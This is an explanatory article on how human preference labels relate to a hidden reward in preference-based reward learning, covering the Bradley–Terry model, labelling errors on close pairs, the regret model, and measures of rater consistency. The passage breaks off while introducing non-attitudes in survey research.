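# Human preference labels as noisy or continuous estimates of a hidden reward

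## What does a preference label say about a hidden reward?

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for giving a system a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns to maximize the total. The reward is easy to define for a board game, but hard to define for a robot that should scramble an egg or a language model that should give a helpful answer. People can still judge which of two attempts went better, so researchers collect many such judgements and fit a reward function that would explain them. This reward is called hidden because nobody observes it, and the judgements are the only evidence of it.

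A standard test case is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of 1.5-second video clips of it. The contractors were to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right or, if the two were roughly tied, the clip in which the centre was higher. Suppose the robot on the left hops twice while the one on the right topples backwards. The contractor presses the left arrow key. Now suppose both robots travel about the same distance and the left one bounces slightly higher. The contractor may well press left again, and the two comparisons then get the same label even though the clips differed much more in the first.

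A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a robot's whole run, and a segment is a clip cut from it, 15 to 60 steps long in these robot tasks. Each step has a hidden reward. A segment's return is the sum of its rewards, and the reward gap is the difference between the returns of the two segments being compared. The preference label is the recorded answer. It is the same whether the worse segment shows a robot toppling over or bouncing slightly lower, though the reward gaps are very different.

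Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores, though they reported this from experience and gave no reliability figures. Their controlled test used a simulated labeller with access to the true reward. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact reward totals, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) cites perceptual studies in which people detected subtler differences and responded less variably when they chose between two items than when they scored one.

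The other reason was to save human effort. Researchers had learned from trajectory comparisons before 2017, but on small problems or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks, using human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 labels, they nearly matched training on the true reward in the simulated robot tasks. Hopper, one of the simulated robots, learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 labels collected in under an hour. A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was, but people can also give that information with a slider, as a later section describes.

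### From reward gap to choice

Nearly all of this work rests on one formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gave the priority to Ernst Zermelo, who seems to have proposed it in 1929 for chess. Write $G_A$ and $G_B$ for the returns of two segments. The probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_A - G_B)}}$$

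Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the reward gap times a scale factor β. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, whatever the gap. As β grows, the choice becomes closer to certain, even when the gap is small. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this model in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and call it "Boltzmann rationality", a common name in the reinforcement-learning literature.

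Take β = 1. If the two Hopper clips differ by 2, the odds of a correct choice are about 7.4 to 1, and the better clip wins 88% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, the odds are 1.22 to 1 and the better clip wins 55% of the time. So on subtle pairs the model itself allows for 45 wrong labels in every hundred, "wrong" meaning that the label favours the clip with the lower hidden return. No carelessness is needed for this. Repetition helps, but slowly. At a gap of 2, the majority of three independent labels is right 96% of the time; at a gap of 0.2, reaching 95% takes about 270 labels. (How often real people err on such pairs is an empirical matter, and the next section takes it up.)

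The reasoning behind the curve goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, tried to put qualities such as the excellence of handwriting on a numerical scale. He observed that the same person gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that the perceived value of an item fluctuates around a most common value. In our terms, the person perceives $G_A$ plus a random error and $G_B$ plus another random error, and picks the item with the larger sum. They pick the item with the lower $G$ when the errors favor it by more than the gap between $G_A$ and $G_B$, which is less likely when the gap is larger.

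The model also needs a distribution for the errors. In Case V, Thurstone's simplest version, the errors are normal, uncorrelated and equally spread for all items. He thought this version suited "rather coarse scaling". Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed, give exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, because the difference of two such errors follows the logistic curve. The scale factor β is then one over the spread of the errors. Bradley found that the normal and logistic versions gave very similar results in practice.

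The assumption of equal spread matters more, because a choice rate measures the gap only as a multiple of the noise. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which specimen B is better than A, C is better than B, and each specimen is 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. The gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, but in both pairs 71% of the judgements favour the better specimen. If some robot clips are harder to read than others, a single β will likewise make ambiguity look like a smaller reward gap.

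### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns a number to each step. Summing its outputs over each of the two segments gives a predicted gap, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a predicted probability for each possible answer. The penalty for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer actually recorded. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

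$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the person chose A, and the reverse if they chose B. Christiano and colleagues set both values to one half for a tie and discarded the pairs that contractors marked "can't tell".

If the reward is a weighted sum of measured features, such as the robot's speed and height, the preference model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two clips' features, with no intercept. Sun and colleagues trace this linear version to 1973 and treat the neural-network reward model as its nonlinear extension.

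A label that contradicts the model's prediction adds more to the loss when the predicted gap is large. At a predicted gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the label agrees and 2.13 if it disagrees. At a gap of 0.2, the two losses are 0.60 and 0.80, so the label's direction makes little difference. An accidental wrong label on an obvious pair can therefore have a large effect on the fit. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make some mistakes however wide the gap. That assumption caps the predicted rate of correct choices at 95% and lowers the 88% in the example above to 84%, while the 55% hardly changes.

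The formula depends only on differences in return. Adding 5 to every step's reward raises the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no choice probability changes. A fitted reward of 3 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other fitted rewards. The unit is also arbitrary because β and the reward appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts fix the zero point and the unit by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero.

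Lang and colleagues restate a theorem that the full set of choice probabilities, for a known β, determines the returns of all trajectories up to one added constant. The curve relating return gaps to choice probabilities is one-to-one, so each probability gives one gap, and the gaps together give every return relative to any chosen starting point. Losing the constant is usually not serious, because adding a constant to all returns does not change which behaviour is best. Missing comparisons between groups of items do more harm. A reward network will output numbers for both poems and code even if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code. *ResponseRank* (2025), on reward models for language, points out that the labels then give no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code.

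### Verdict, sign or size

There are three ways to take a label, and much of the disagreement about noisy preferences comes from sliding between them.

A preference label can be read as a verdict that the chosen clip has the higher return. Christiano and colleagues read labels this way when they define what it means for a reward function to generate someone's preferences, and their simulated labeller always picks the clip with the higher true return. Read this way, labels give only the order of the clips. Sun and colleagues argue that order is enough for a reward model that only has to pick the best of several answers, and they show that ordinary classifiers can do that job. An agent that faces chance outcomes also needs to know the sizes of the rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, but a coin-flip between the worst and best outcomes averages 1.5 in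 the first case and 0.75 in the second, so the agent should choose the coin-flip over a sure 1 only in the first case.

One can also treat the label as a noisy measurement of the gap's sign, as the cross-entropy loss does. Someone who knows that the clips' rewards differ by 0.2, but has no idea which is higher, should be 55% confident after one label that the preferred clip has the higher reward. A single label is therefore weak evidence when the gap is small.

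A single binary choice can't show how large the reward gap between two options is, but the rate at which people choose each option can be used to estimate it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, choosing the left option 88 times in a hundred implies a gap of about 2, and choosing it 55 times implies a gap of 0.2. Oddly, noise makes this possible. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise determine the reward more precisely than error-free comparisons do, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, with every pair judged many times.

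Real data sets fall far short of that. If people choose the left answer 55 times out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the reward gap runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so it isn't even clear which answer has the higher reward. Even a hundred labels per pair is rare in language-model work, where Sun and colleagues note that each answer typically appears in one comparison, which is labelled once. The reward model must then estimate the size of the gap by generalising across similar pairs, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how similar the pairs are.

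Labels with too little noise also cause problems. If one group of items beats another every time, the best-fitting gap between the groups is infinite, a case that Bradley treats separately. In a neural network, the penalty on large weights keeps the gap finite, but the size of the fitted gap then depends more on the strength of that penalty than on what the labellers thought.

### Whose randomness?

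Suppose a hundred contractors each judge the same pair of Hopper clips once, and 55 choose the left clip. The contractors might all be inconsistent, each choosing the left clip 55% of the time if asked repeatedly. The 45 minority labels would then be errors about a shared reward. Alternatively, each contractor might give the same answer every time, with 55 caring more about height and 45 caring more about distance. The minority labels would then be correct reports of a different reward. Both cases produce the same records and therefore the same likelihood, so the fitted reward gap between the clips is 0.2 in either case.

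Thurstone distinguished the two situations. His Case I concerns one observer who judges repeatedly, and his Case II concerns a group whose members judge each pair once. He used the same equation for both, but for the group he had to assume that perceived values are normally distributed across people. He called this assumption safe so long as the group isn't "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Modern papers differ in which situation they model. Lang and colleagues model one person who chooses with some randomness. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from annotators who are each perfectly consistent but biased in their own way, and add that other assumptions lead to the same model.

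Bradley's chapter gives an example of how pooling can hide disagreement between judges. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. Fitted to each judge separately, the model gives the first judge a 90% chance of preferring the second diet to the first, and the other judge a 36% chance. Fitted to the pooled data, it gives 63%, which could equally describe a single judge who finds a modest difference between the two diets. The pooled data show no significant difference between the diets, but the test for disagreement between the judges is clearly positive. Bradley could run that test only because the records identified the judge for each comparison.

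Repeated questions to the same person are therefore much more informative than their number suggests. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes anonymous binary labels, repeated labels from the same annotator, and labels with an option to abstain, and examines which causes of disagreement each can identify. The option to abstain matters because forcing a choice from someone who has no preference adds another source of apparent noise.

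The item that wins most comparisons can differ from the one with the highest average reward. Say that 60% of people prefer A by a gap of 2 and 40% prefer B by a gap of 4, with β = 1 for everyone. B is ahead by 0.4 on average, but A wins 54% of the comparisons, because the curve flattens at large gaps and the minority's stronger preference adds little to B's share of wins. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that with one comparison per person, no number of people is enough to recover the average in general. It shows that a modest number of repeats per person and task is enough, growing only with the logarithm of one over the smallest average gap to be resolved. Even that many may be hard to collect. On a public chatbot-comparison site cited in the paper, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer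 than three each on average.

A partial remedy is to give each annotator a personal β. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares the plain models, which assume the same noise level for everyone, with variants that give less weight to an erratic annotator's labels. A personal β accounts for differences in how carefully people judge, but not in what they want. If β can't go below zero, the best fit for someone who consistently disagrees with the majority is a value near zero, the same as for someone choosing at random.

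## How often do people choose wrongly when two trajectories are nearly alike?

Researchers can count wrong choices in simulated robot tasks because these tasks come with a reward formula. A computer can add up the reward along each clip to get its return, which the labeller doesn't see. The match rate is the share of labels that favour the clip with the higher return. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rate should fall towards 50% as the difference between the two returns shrinks.

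Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) found in *S-EPOA* that labellers chose the clip with the higher return less often as the gap in return between the two clips shrank. The labellers compared 60 pairs at each gap size. The clips were 50 steps (1.5 seconds) long and came from four simulated tasks, which were a two-legged "cheetah" running, a two-legged walker running, a four-legged robot walking, and a four-legged robot running. Written instructions ranked the criteria for judging them. For the walker, standing upright came first, then speed, then distance covered.

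The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. With 60 labels and a true match rate of 75%, the observed rate could easily fall between 64% and 86%. The labellers were also the paper's authors, though the paper doesn't report how many took part. They knew the tasks well and knew what the experiment was for. Hired labellers would probably make more mistakes, and knowing the purpose may have influenced the authors' choices.

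The number of wrong labels in a data set depends on how many close pairs it contains, and some common training methods produce many close pairs. One trains several reward models at once and asks people about the pairs on which the models disagree most. Mu and colleagues show that, if every model's estimates scatter equally around the true returns, this disagreement tends to grow as the gap between the true returns shrinks. The models all predict the same answer with high confidence when the gap is wide, but small differences between their estimates are enough to produce opposite predictions when it is close to zero.

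Mu and colleagues simulated a labeller who answers at random whenever the returns of the two full runs differ by less than 30% of the recent average. Depending on the task, 64% to 76% of the pairs that the disagreement method picked fell below that threshold. Half of the random answers would be right by luck, so this labeller would get 32% to 38% of those pairs wrong. Their own method picks pairs that are easier to tell apart. The 30% threshold is an assumption, and real people may do better or worse.

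### Errors when the true gap is known

A task without robots gives a cleaner measurement. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) re-analysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap on every trial. The gap ranged from zero (a tie) to three levels.

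The pooled choices follow a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with a slope of 1.14 per level. This slope plays the part of β. At a gap of one level, the odds of a correct choice are about 3.1 to 1, so people choose the better bar about 76% of the time. Individual slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, which imply very different accuracies:

| Slope per level | One level apart | Two levels apart | Three levels apart |
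|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (least sensitive person) | 61% | 71% | 79% |
| 1.14 (all choices pooled) | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| 2.70 (most sensitive person) | 94% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

On the closest pairs that had a right answer, the least sensitive person chose wrongly about 39% of the time and the most sensitive about 6%. The pooled figure lies between guessing and certainty, a result that the threshold rule in Mu and colleagues' simulation doesn't allow for.

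A model that gives everyone the same β can mispredict accuracy when people differ this much. Suppose the least and most sensitive people each supply half the labels. Together they are right 77% of the time at a gap of one level. A single logistic curve that fits this figure predicts 98% accuracy at three levels, but the two would be right only 90% of the time, because the less sensitive person still makes many mistakes there. Some errors on easy pairs may therefore come from a minority of labellers who find every pair hard.

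Xing also measured how much an analyst learns from a single label, in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label in this experiment carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better (the sign of the gap), about as much as an answer from a source that is right 82% of the time. The label carried only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Wide gaps favoured the left bar as often as the right one, so the answer "left" was about equally likely whatever the size.

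Response times were more informative about the size of the gap, at 0.035 bits per choice. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds at the widest gap. A single response time is still weak evidence, but it adds information about the gap that repeated labels cannot, because people with different slopes can be right equally often at very different gaps. Someone with a slope of 0.45 is right 79% of the time at a gap of three levels, and so is someone with a slope of 2.70 at a gap of half a level, which is one sixth the size. Response times alone don't determine the size of the gap either, since they depend on how hard a person finds the pair, as Xing points out.

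People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. At any given gap, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it. On a tied pair, that would mean choosing the bar 71% of the time. The data can't show whether looking longer at a bar makes people choose it or whether people look longer at the bar they are already leaning towards.

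These results concern perception, not preference. Everyone had the same target angle, so nobody had a reason to prefer the worse bar, and every mismatch was an error. There is also no known way to convert angles into units of robot reward, so the 76% isn't an estimate for Hopper clips. I expect the large differences between people to carry over to video clips, but someone would have to measure that.

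### Labels that contradict the reward

In a robot task, the "true" reward is a formula that somebody wrote, and labellers may care about something else. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared human labels with the reward in two data sets, pen-human and pen-cloned, in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The reward contradicted 60% of the labels in pen-human and 55% in pen-cloned. The researchers concluded that the labels were exceptionally noisy.

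The labels in pen-human match the reward 40% of the time, so reversing every label would raise the match rate to 60%. Random errors of the Bradley–Terry kind can lower the expected match rate only to 50%, the same rate as tossing a coin. Chance could explain the rest of the gap only if there were few labels. About 100 labels are enough to distinguish a match rate of 40% from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level, and about 400 are enough to distinguish 45% from 50%.

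The results of the policies that Yang and colleagues trained on these labels are also hard to interpret. When they flipped labels at random in tasks with a four-legged robot, performance dropped as the share of flipped labels approached one half. Yet on pen-human and pen-cloned, their method scored 70 and 89, while the weakest method in the comparison scored 4.5 and 14. The labels may have contained useful information that the match rate doesn't capture. Or they may have mattered little, because the method first learns from unlabelled recordings and, on the pen tasks, also gives some weight to imitating them.

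*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that labellers sometimes knowingly go against the reward. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with each clip's return shown above it as a reference for pairs that were hard to judge. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most labellers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. They could read both returns, so they can't have misjudged which was higher. The paper gives no counts, so it isn't clear how common this pattern was.

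The reward formula helps explain such choices. It depends on how far the window is from its open position and how far the robot's hand is from the handle, not on how smoothly the robot moves. It also favors clips that begin with the window already open. A robot that rests its hand on the handle of an open window earns the maximum reward of 10 per step, or 500 over a 50-step clip, while one that pulls the window open during the clip earns less until the window is nearly open. A person asked which robot did better could reasonably choose the one that opened the window.

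Written instructions don't always prevent labellers from disagreeing with the hidden reward. In the four-legged robot walking task that Mu and colleagues used, the reward multiplies uprightness by speed, but speed above half a metre per second earns nothing extra. Labellers were told to favour the faster robot if both were standing. Suppose one robot walks at 0.6 metres per second with an uprightness score of 0.99, and another walks at 0.9 metres per second with a score of 0.98. Over 50 steps, their returns are 49.5 and 49.0. A labeller who follows the instructions will choose the faster robot, which has the lower return, so that label lowers the match rate. We don't know whether the experiment included such pairs, but they would fall among the pairs with small gaps in return, where the match rate was lowest.

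### Return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by the quality of the decisions in it. The usual model assumes that people judge a clip by its return, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return because it covers only part of a run. The partial return leaves out how good the situation is at the start and end of the clip.

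Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour. Let the value $V$ of a state be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from that state onwards. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip with return $G$ is

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[G + V(\text{end})\big]$$

The first term is the highest total reward available when the clip begins. The bracket is the reward collected during the clip plus the highest total still available afterwards. Regret is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The regret model keeps the logistic curve but replaces the difference in return with the difference in regret, so in this model people tend to choose the clip with less regret.

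A robot on a grid, for example, loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. It starts four steps away, so the value of its starting state is −4. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal and ends two steps from it, and in clip B it takes two steps away and ends six steps from it. Both clips have a return of −2. The regret of A is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the regret of B is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The partial-return model predicts an even split between the clips, while the regret model with β = 1 predicts that 98% of choices will favour A.

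The two models can also rank clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one car that speeds towards a brick wall, in a clip that ends just before the crash, and another that escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash subtracts 100 points and a scrape subtracts 5, that the first car started out safe, and that the second could do no better than a scrape. The first clip then has a return of 0 and a regret of 100, while the second has a return of −5 and a regret of 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, and a researcher who judged their choices by return would count each of those choices as an error.

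When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares each action's average result with that of the best action available at that moment. Suppose a safe action brings 0 points, while a gamble brings either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth half a point on average, so taking it is the better decision. Someone who judges by return prefers the safe clip to a clip in which the gamble fails, but someone who judges by regret prefers the failed gamble. If the prize drops from 11 to 9, the gamble loses half a point on average, and someone who judges by regret prefers the safe clip even to one in which the gamble wins.

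In this example, error-free labels that follow return give only the order of the outcomes, not the sizes of the rewards. That order is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, so an analyst can't work out which action is better. A person who judges by regret gives different answers for the two prizes, so even error-free comparisons of single trajectories show which action to take. Knox and colleagues point out that Skalse and colleagues compare probability distributions over trajectories instead of single trajectories.

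To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues asked online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare clips of an agent making deliveries on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, running into a sheep lost 50, and either ended the run. Each ordinary move lost 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, while coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better than the partial-return model did, and learning with it produced behaviour that fitted human preferences better. The delivery task had no chance events, so the results don't show whether people overlook bad luck.

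The choice between the models also affects training. Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless if all runs have the same length, but not if a run ends at the goal. In the grid example, adding 2 points per step turns each loss of 1 into a gain of 1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. The partial-return model predicts the same labels after this change, because the difference in total reward between equally long clips is the same, while the regret model predicts different labels because the best behaviour has changed. Knox and colleagues found that, with both human and simulated labels, the partial-return model did very badly in grid tasks of this kind unless they added a workaround.

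The regret model assumes a more capable labeller. People can prefer optimal behaviour only if they recognise it, and Knox and colleagues expect labellers to miss it more often where they have little expertise. The researchers also suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. If so, neither model will suit every data set.

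### Which mismatches are errors?

A simulator's formula is only a stand-in for the hidden reward, so a label that contradicts the formula may still accurately reflect what the labeller values.

Misreading a close pair is always an error, and every mismatch in the bar experiment is of this kind. Misreadings probably explain most of the fall in Mu and colleagues' match rate, but the fall doesn't prove it. The rate could also fall because the labeller's standard differs slightly from the formula. Such small differences matter most when the formula scores the two clips almost equally, as with the walking robots.

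The volunteers who preferred the less clumsy robot, with both returns on the screen, were not making this kind of error, and neither is someone who prefers the car that scrapes the wall. In these cases the analyst has the wrong model of the person, and collecting more labels will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong reward.

The pen labels are harder to classify. If labellers make random errors at the same rate on every pair, their standard and the reward formula must rank at least 60% of the pairs in opposite orders for 60% of the labels to contradict the reward. With a random error rate of 20%, the figure rises to two-thirds. That seems like a lot of disagreement about how to handle a pen. The numbers would look the same if the files had mixed up which clip won, so I wouldn't treat these data as a measurement of human error until someone has ruled that out and compared the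 labels with regret as well as reward.

Researchers can also design comparisons that avoid some of the ambiguity. If both clips start from the same state and run to the end of the task, and nothing in the task is random, return and regret always rank them in the same order. A label that disagrees with that order is then either an error or a preference that neither measure captures, such as a dislike of clumsy movement. Asking the same person again can help distinguish the two, because a random error is less likely to recur than a stable preference.

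## How consistent are people with themselves and with one another?

Researchers can measure consistency without knowing the hidden reward. Test–retest reliability compares one person's answers to the same question at different times, and inter-rater reliability compares different people's answers to it. Low reliability on either measure limits how much researchers can learn from a single label. Consistent answers may still be wrong, because people can share a mistake or repeat one.

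### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same answer. It is easy to overrate, because two people who answer without looking will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

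Suppose every pair shows a fast robot and a cautious one, and two people agree on 75% of the pairs. Kappa then depends on how often each of them picks the cautious robot:

| Each person picks the cautious robot | Agreement expected by chance | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 70% of the time | 58% | 75% | 0.40 |
| 80% of the time | 68% | 75% | 0.22 |

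Kappa also depends on how the labels are coded. If the analyst records "left" and "right" instead, and the software shuffles the sides, each person picks left about half the time, and the labels behind the bottom row give a kappa of 0.50. The bottom row's lower kappa leaves out any agreement that comes from a shared taste for caution, which may be exactly what the reward model should learn. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use remembered preferences, reports an extreme case of high agreement with low kappa. In one quality check, the first annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the second accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.

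Two people who each choose the better option 85% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only about 75% of pairs, so agreement at that level doesn't require careless people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists agreement rates from earlier preference data of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless chatbot answers, and 60% for music. With shuffled sides and no ties, chance agreement is 50%, and these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.5, 0.26 and 0.2. Agreement between people approached 80% in *TaP* (2025), but that raw rate isn't comparable with the others because people could also answer "tie", which changes the chance level.

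Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, incomplete data and graded answers. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a graded scale, ratings of 80 and 75 count as a smaller disagreement than 80 and 10.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The version called ICC(2,1) describes one rating by one randomly chosen person:

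$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{V_{\text{item}}}{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{rater}} + V_{\text{residual}}}$$

$V_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance due to some people being more generous than others, and $V_{\text{residual}}$ covers everything else. ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k people's ratings.

### The same question three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two language-model answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The model had access to facts about the participant when it wrote one answer but not the other. They gave their preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

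They favoured the same answer in 51 of the 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs they had first called "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for pairs they had called "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, since a wider reward gap should make choices more repeatable. The sample is too small to confirm the difference, because one this large would arise about one time in six even if the two true rates were equal. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 57% to 77%, which is too narrow because it treats the 75 answers as independent when they came from only ten people.

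Changed answers on a retest also overstate the error in each label, because both answers contain error. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will repeat a choice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The 24 changed answers weren't necessarily all reversals, since moves to "about the same" also count as changes. But some participants may have remembered their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

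The researchers therefore fitted and tested their reward model only on 291 pairs with a clear preference. This gives cleaner labels but leaves the model untested on the pairs where people waver most.

People who compare videos of robots have further reasons to change their answers. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had compared clips of a robot arm moving cans into bins. One participant first thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. When he saw the robot pick up a fallen can, he changed the priority he gave to collisions. A test before that moment and a retest after it would have counted his learning as noise. Other participants overlooked details, and some expected to tire over a longer session.

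Lyu and colleagues then built an interface that marks unusual features of each clip and when they occur. In a test where 42 people each labelled 105 pairs, those using it were significantly more consistent than those using an ordinary interface, though they took longer. So part of people's apparent unreliability depends on how the comparison is presented.

### One rater and nine raters

Broukhim and colleagues asked online workers to rate language-model answers to 100 prompts, two answers per prompt, on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number. One group read the answers, and another heard them in a synthetic voice. After an attention check, 94 people remained, and each answer had about nine ratings in each format. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of those ratings was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, a difference that chance could explain.

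The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability $r$ of one rating into the reliability $R_k$ of an average of $k$ ratings:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad r = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)\,R_k}$$

Averaging the ratings of $k$ raters increases reliability because it leaves the differences between items unchanged and divides the rest of the variance by $k$. If nine raters together reach a reliability of 0.80, one rater has a reliability of 0.80 / (9 − 8 × 0.80), which is 0.31. Broukhim and colleagues report single-rater values of 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text. The match with the audio value checks the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, because the single-rater and panel figures come from the same estimated variances.

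At a reliability of 0.31, less than a third of the variance in individual ratings comes from differences between the answers. One person's rating correlates at about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31) with the average that an unlimited panel would give, while the average of nine people's ratings correlates with it at about 0.89. Each additional rater helps less. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 20 people for audio and 29 for text.

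These figures describe ratings of single answers, but a reward model usually learns from choices between two. Krippendorff's alpha for the choice between A, tie and B was only 0.16 for audio and 0.22 for text when the options were treated as an ordered scale. It was near zero when they were treated as unordered. Broukhim and colleagues attribute this to the shuffled order of the answers, since two people who liked the same answer could record opposite letters.

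They also checked how often one person's rating favored the same answer as the whole panel's ratings. They grouped the prompts by the gap between an AI model's scores for the two answers. Where the gap was largest, a single person's rating agreed with the panel 76–78% of the time. Where it was smallest, they agreed 49–52% of the time, about what chance would give.

Averages over enough labels can still be very stable. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people made probability judgements on 30 items that others had already rated, and the old and new item averages had a rank correlation of 0.98. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an advertisement should go before, early in, late in or after a chatbot's answer. They repeatedly split their 258 conversations into random halves and estimated the appeal of each position from each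 half. The split-half reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it didn't.

Each half of the advertising data had hundreds of comparisons for estimating only four scores, so errors in individual labels could average out. But a language model trained on the same labels predicted individual held-out answers (first, second or tie) correctly only 51% of the time with the "sponsored" label and 56% without it, averaged over six questions about each pair. Weaknesses in the model and noise in the labels may both have contributed to the wrong predictions.

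A stable average may also hold only for the conditions that produced it. The reading and listening panels in Broukhim and colleagues' study favoured the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, which is no better than chance. Some of the reversals must come from near-ties, because agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear winners. But near-ties may not explain all of them, since the winner changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35% of the self-contained ones. Listeners and readers may have given the earlier conversation different weight. If so, adding readers would make their average more precise without bringing it closer to what listeners want.

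### Answers made up on the spot

Averaging labels recovers a preference only if the labels reflect one. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't reflect any preference. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference-based reward learning with language models. Their argument starts from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

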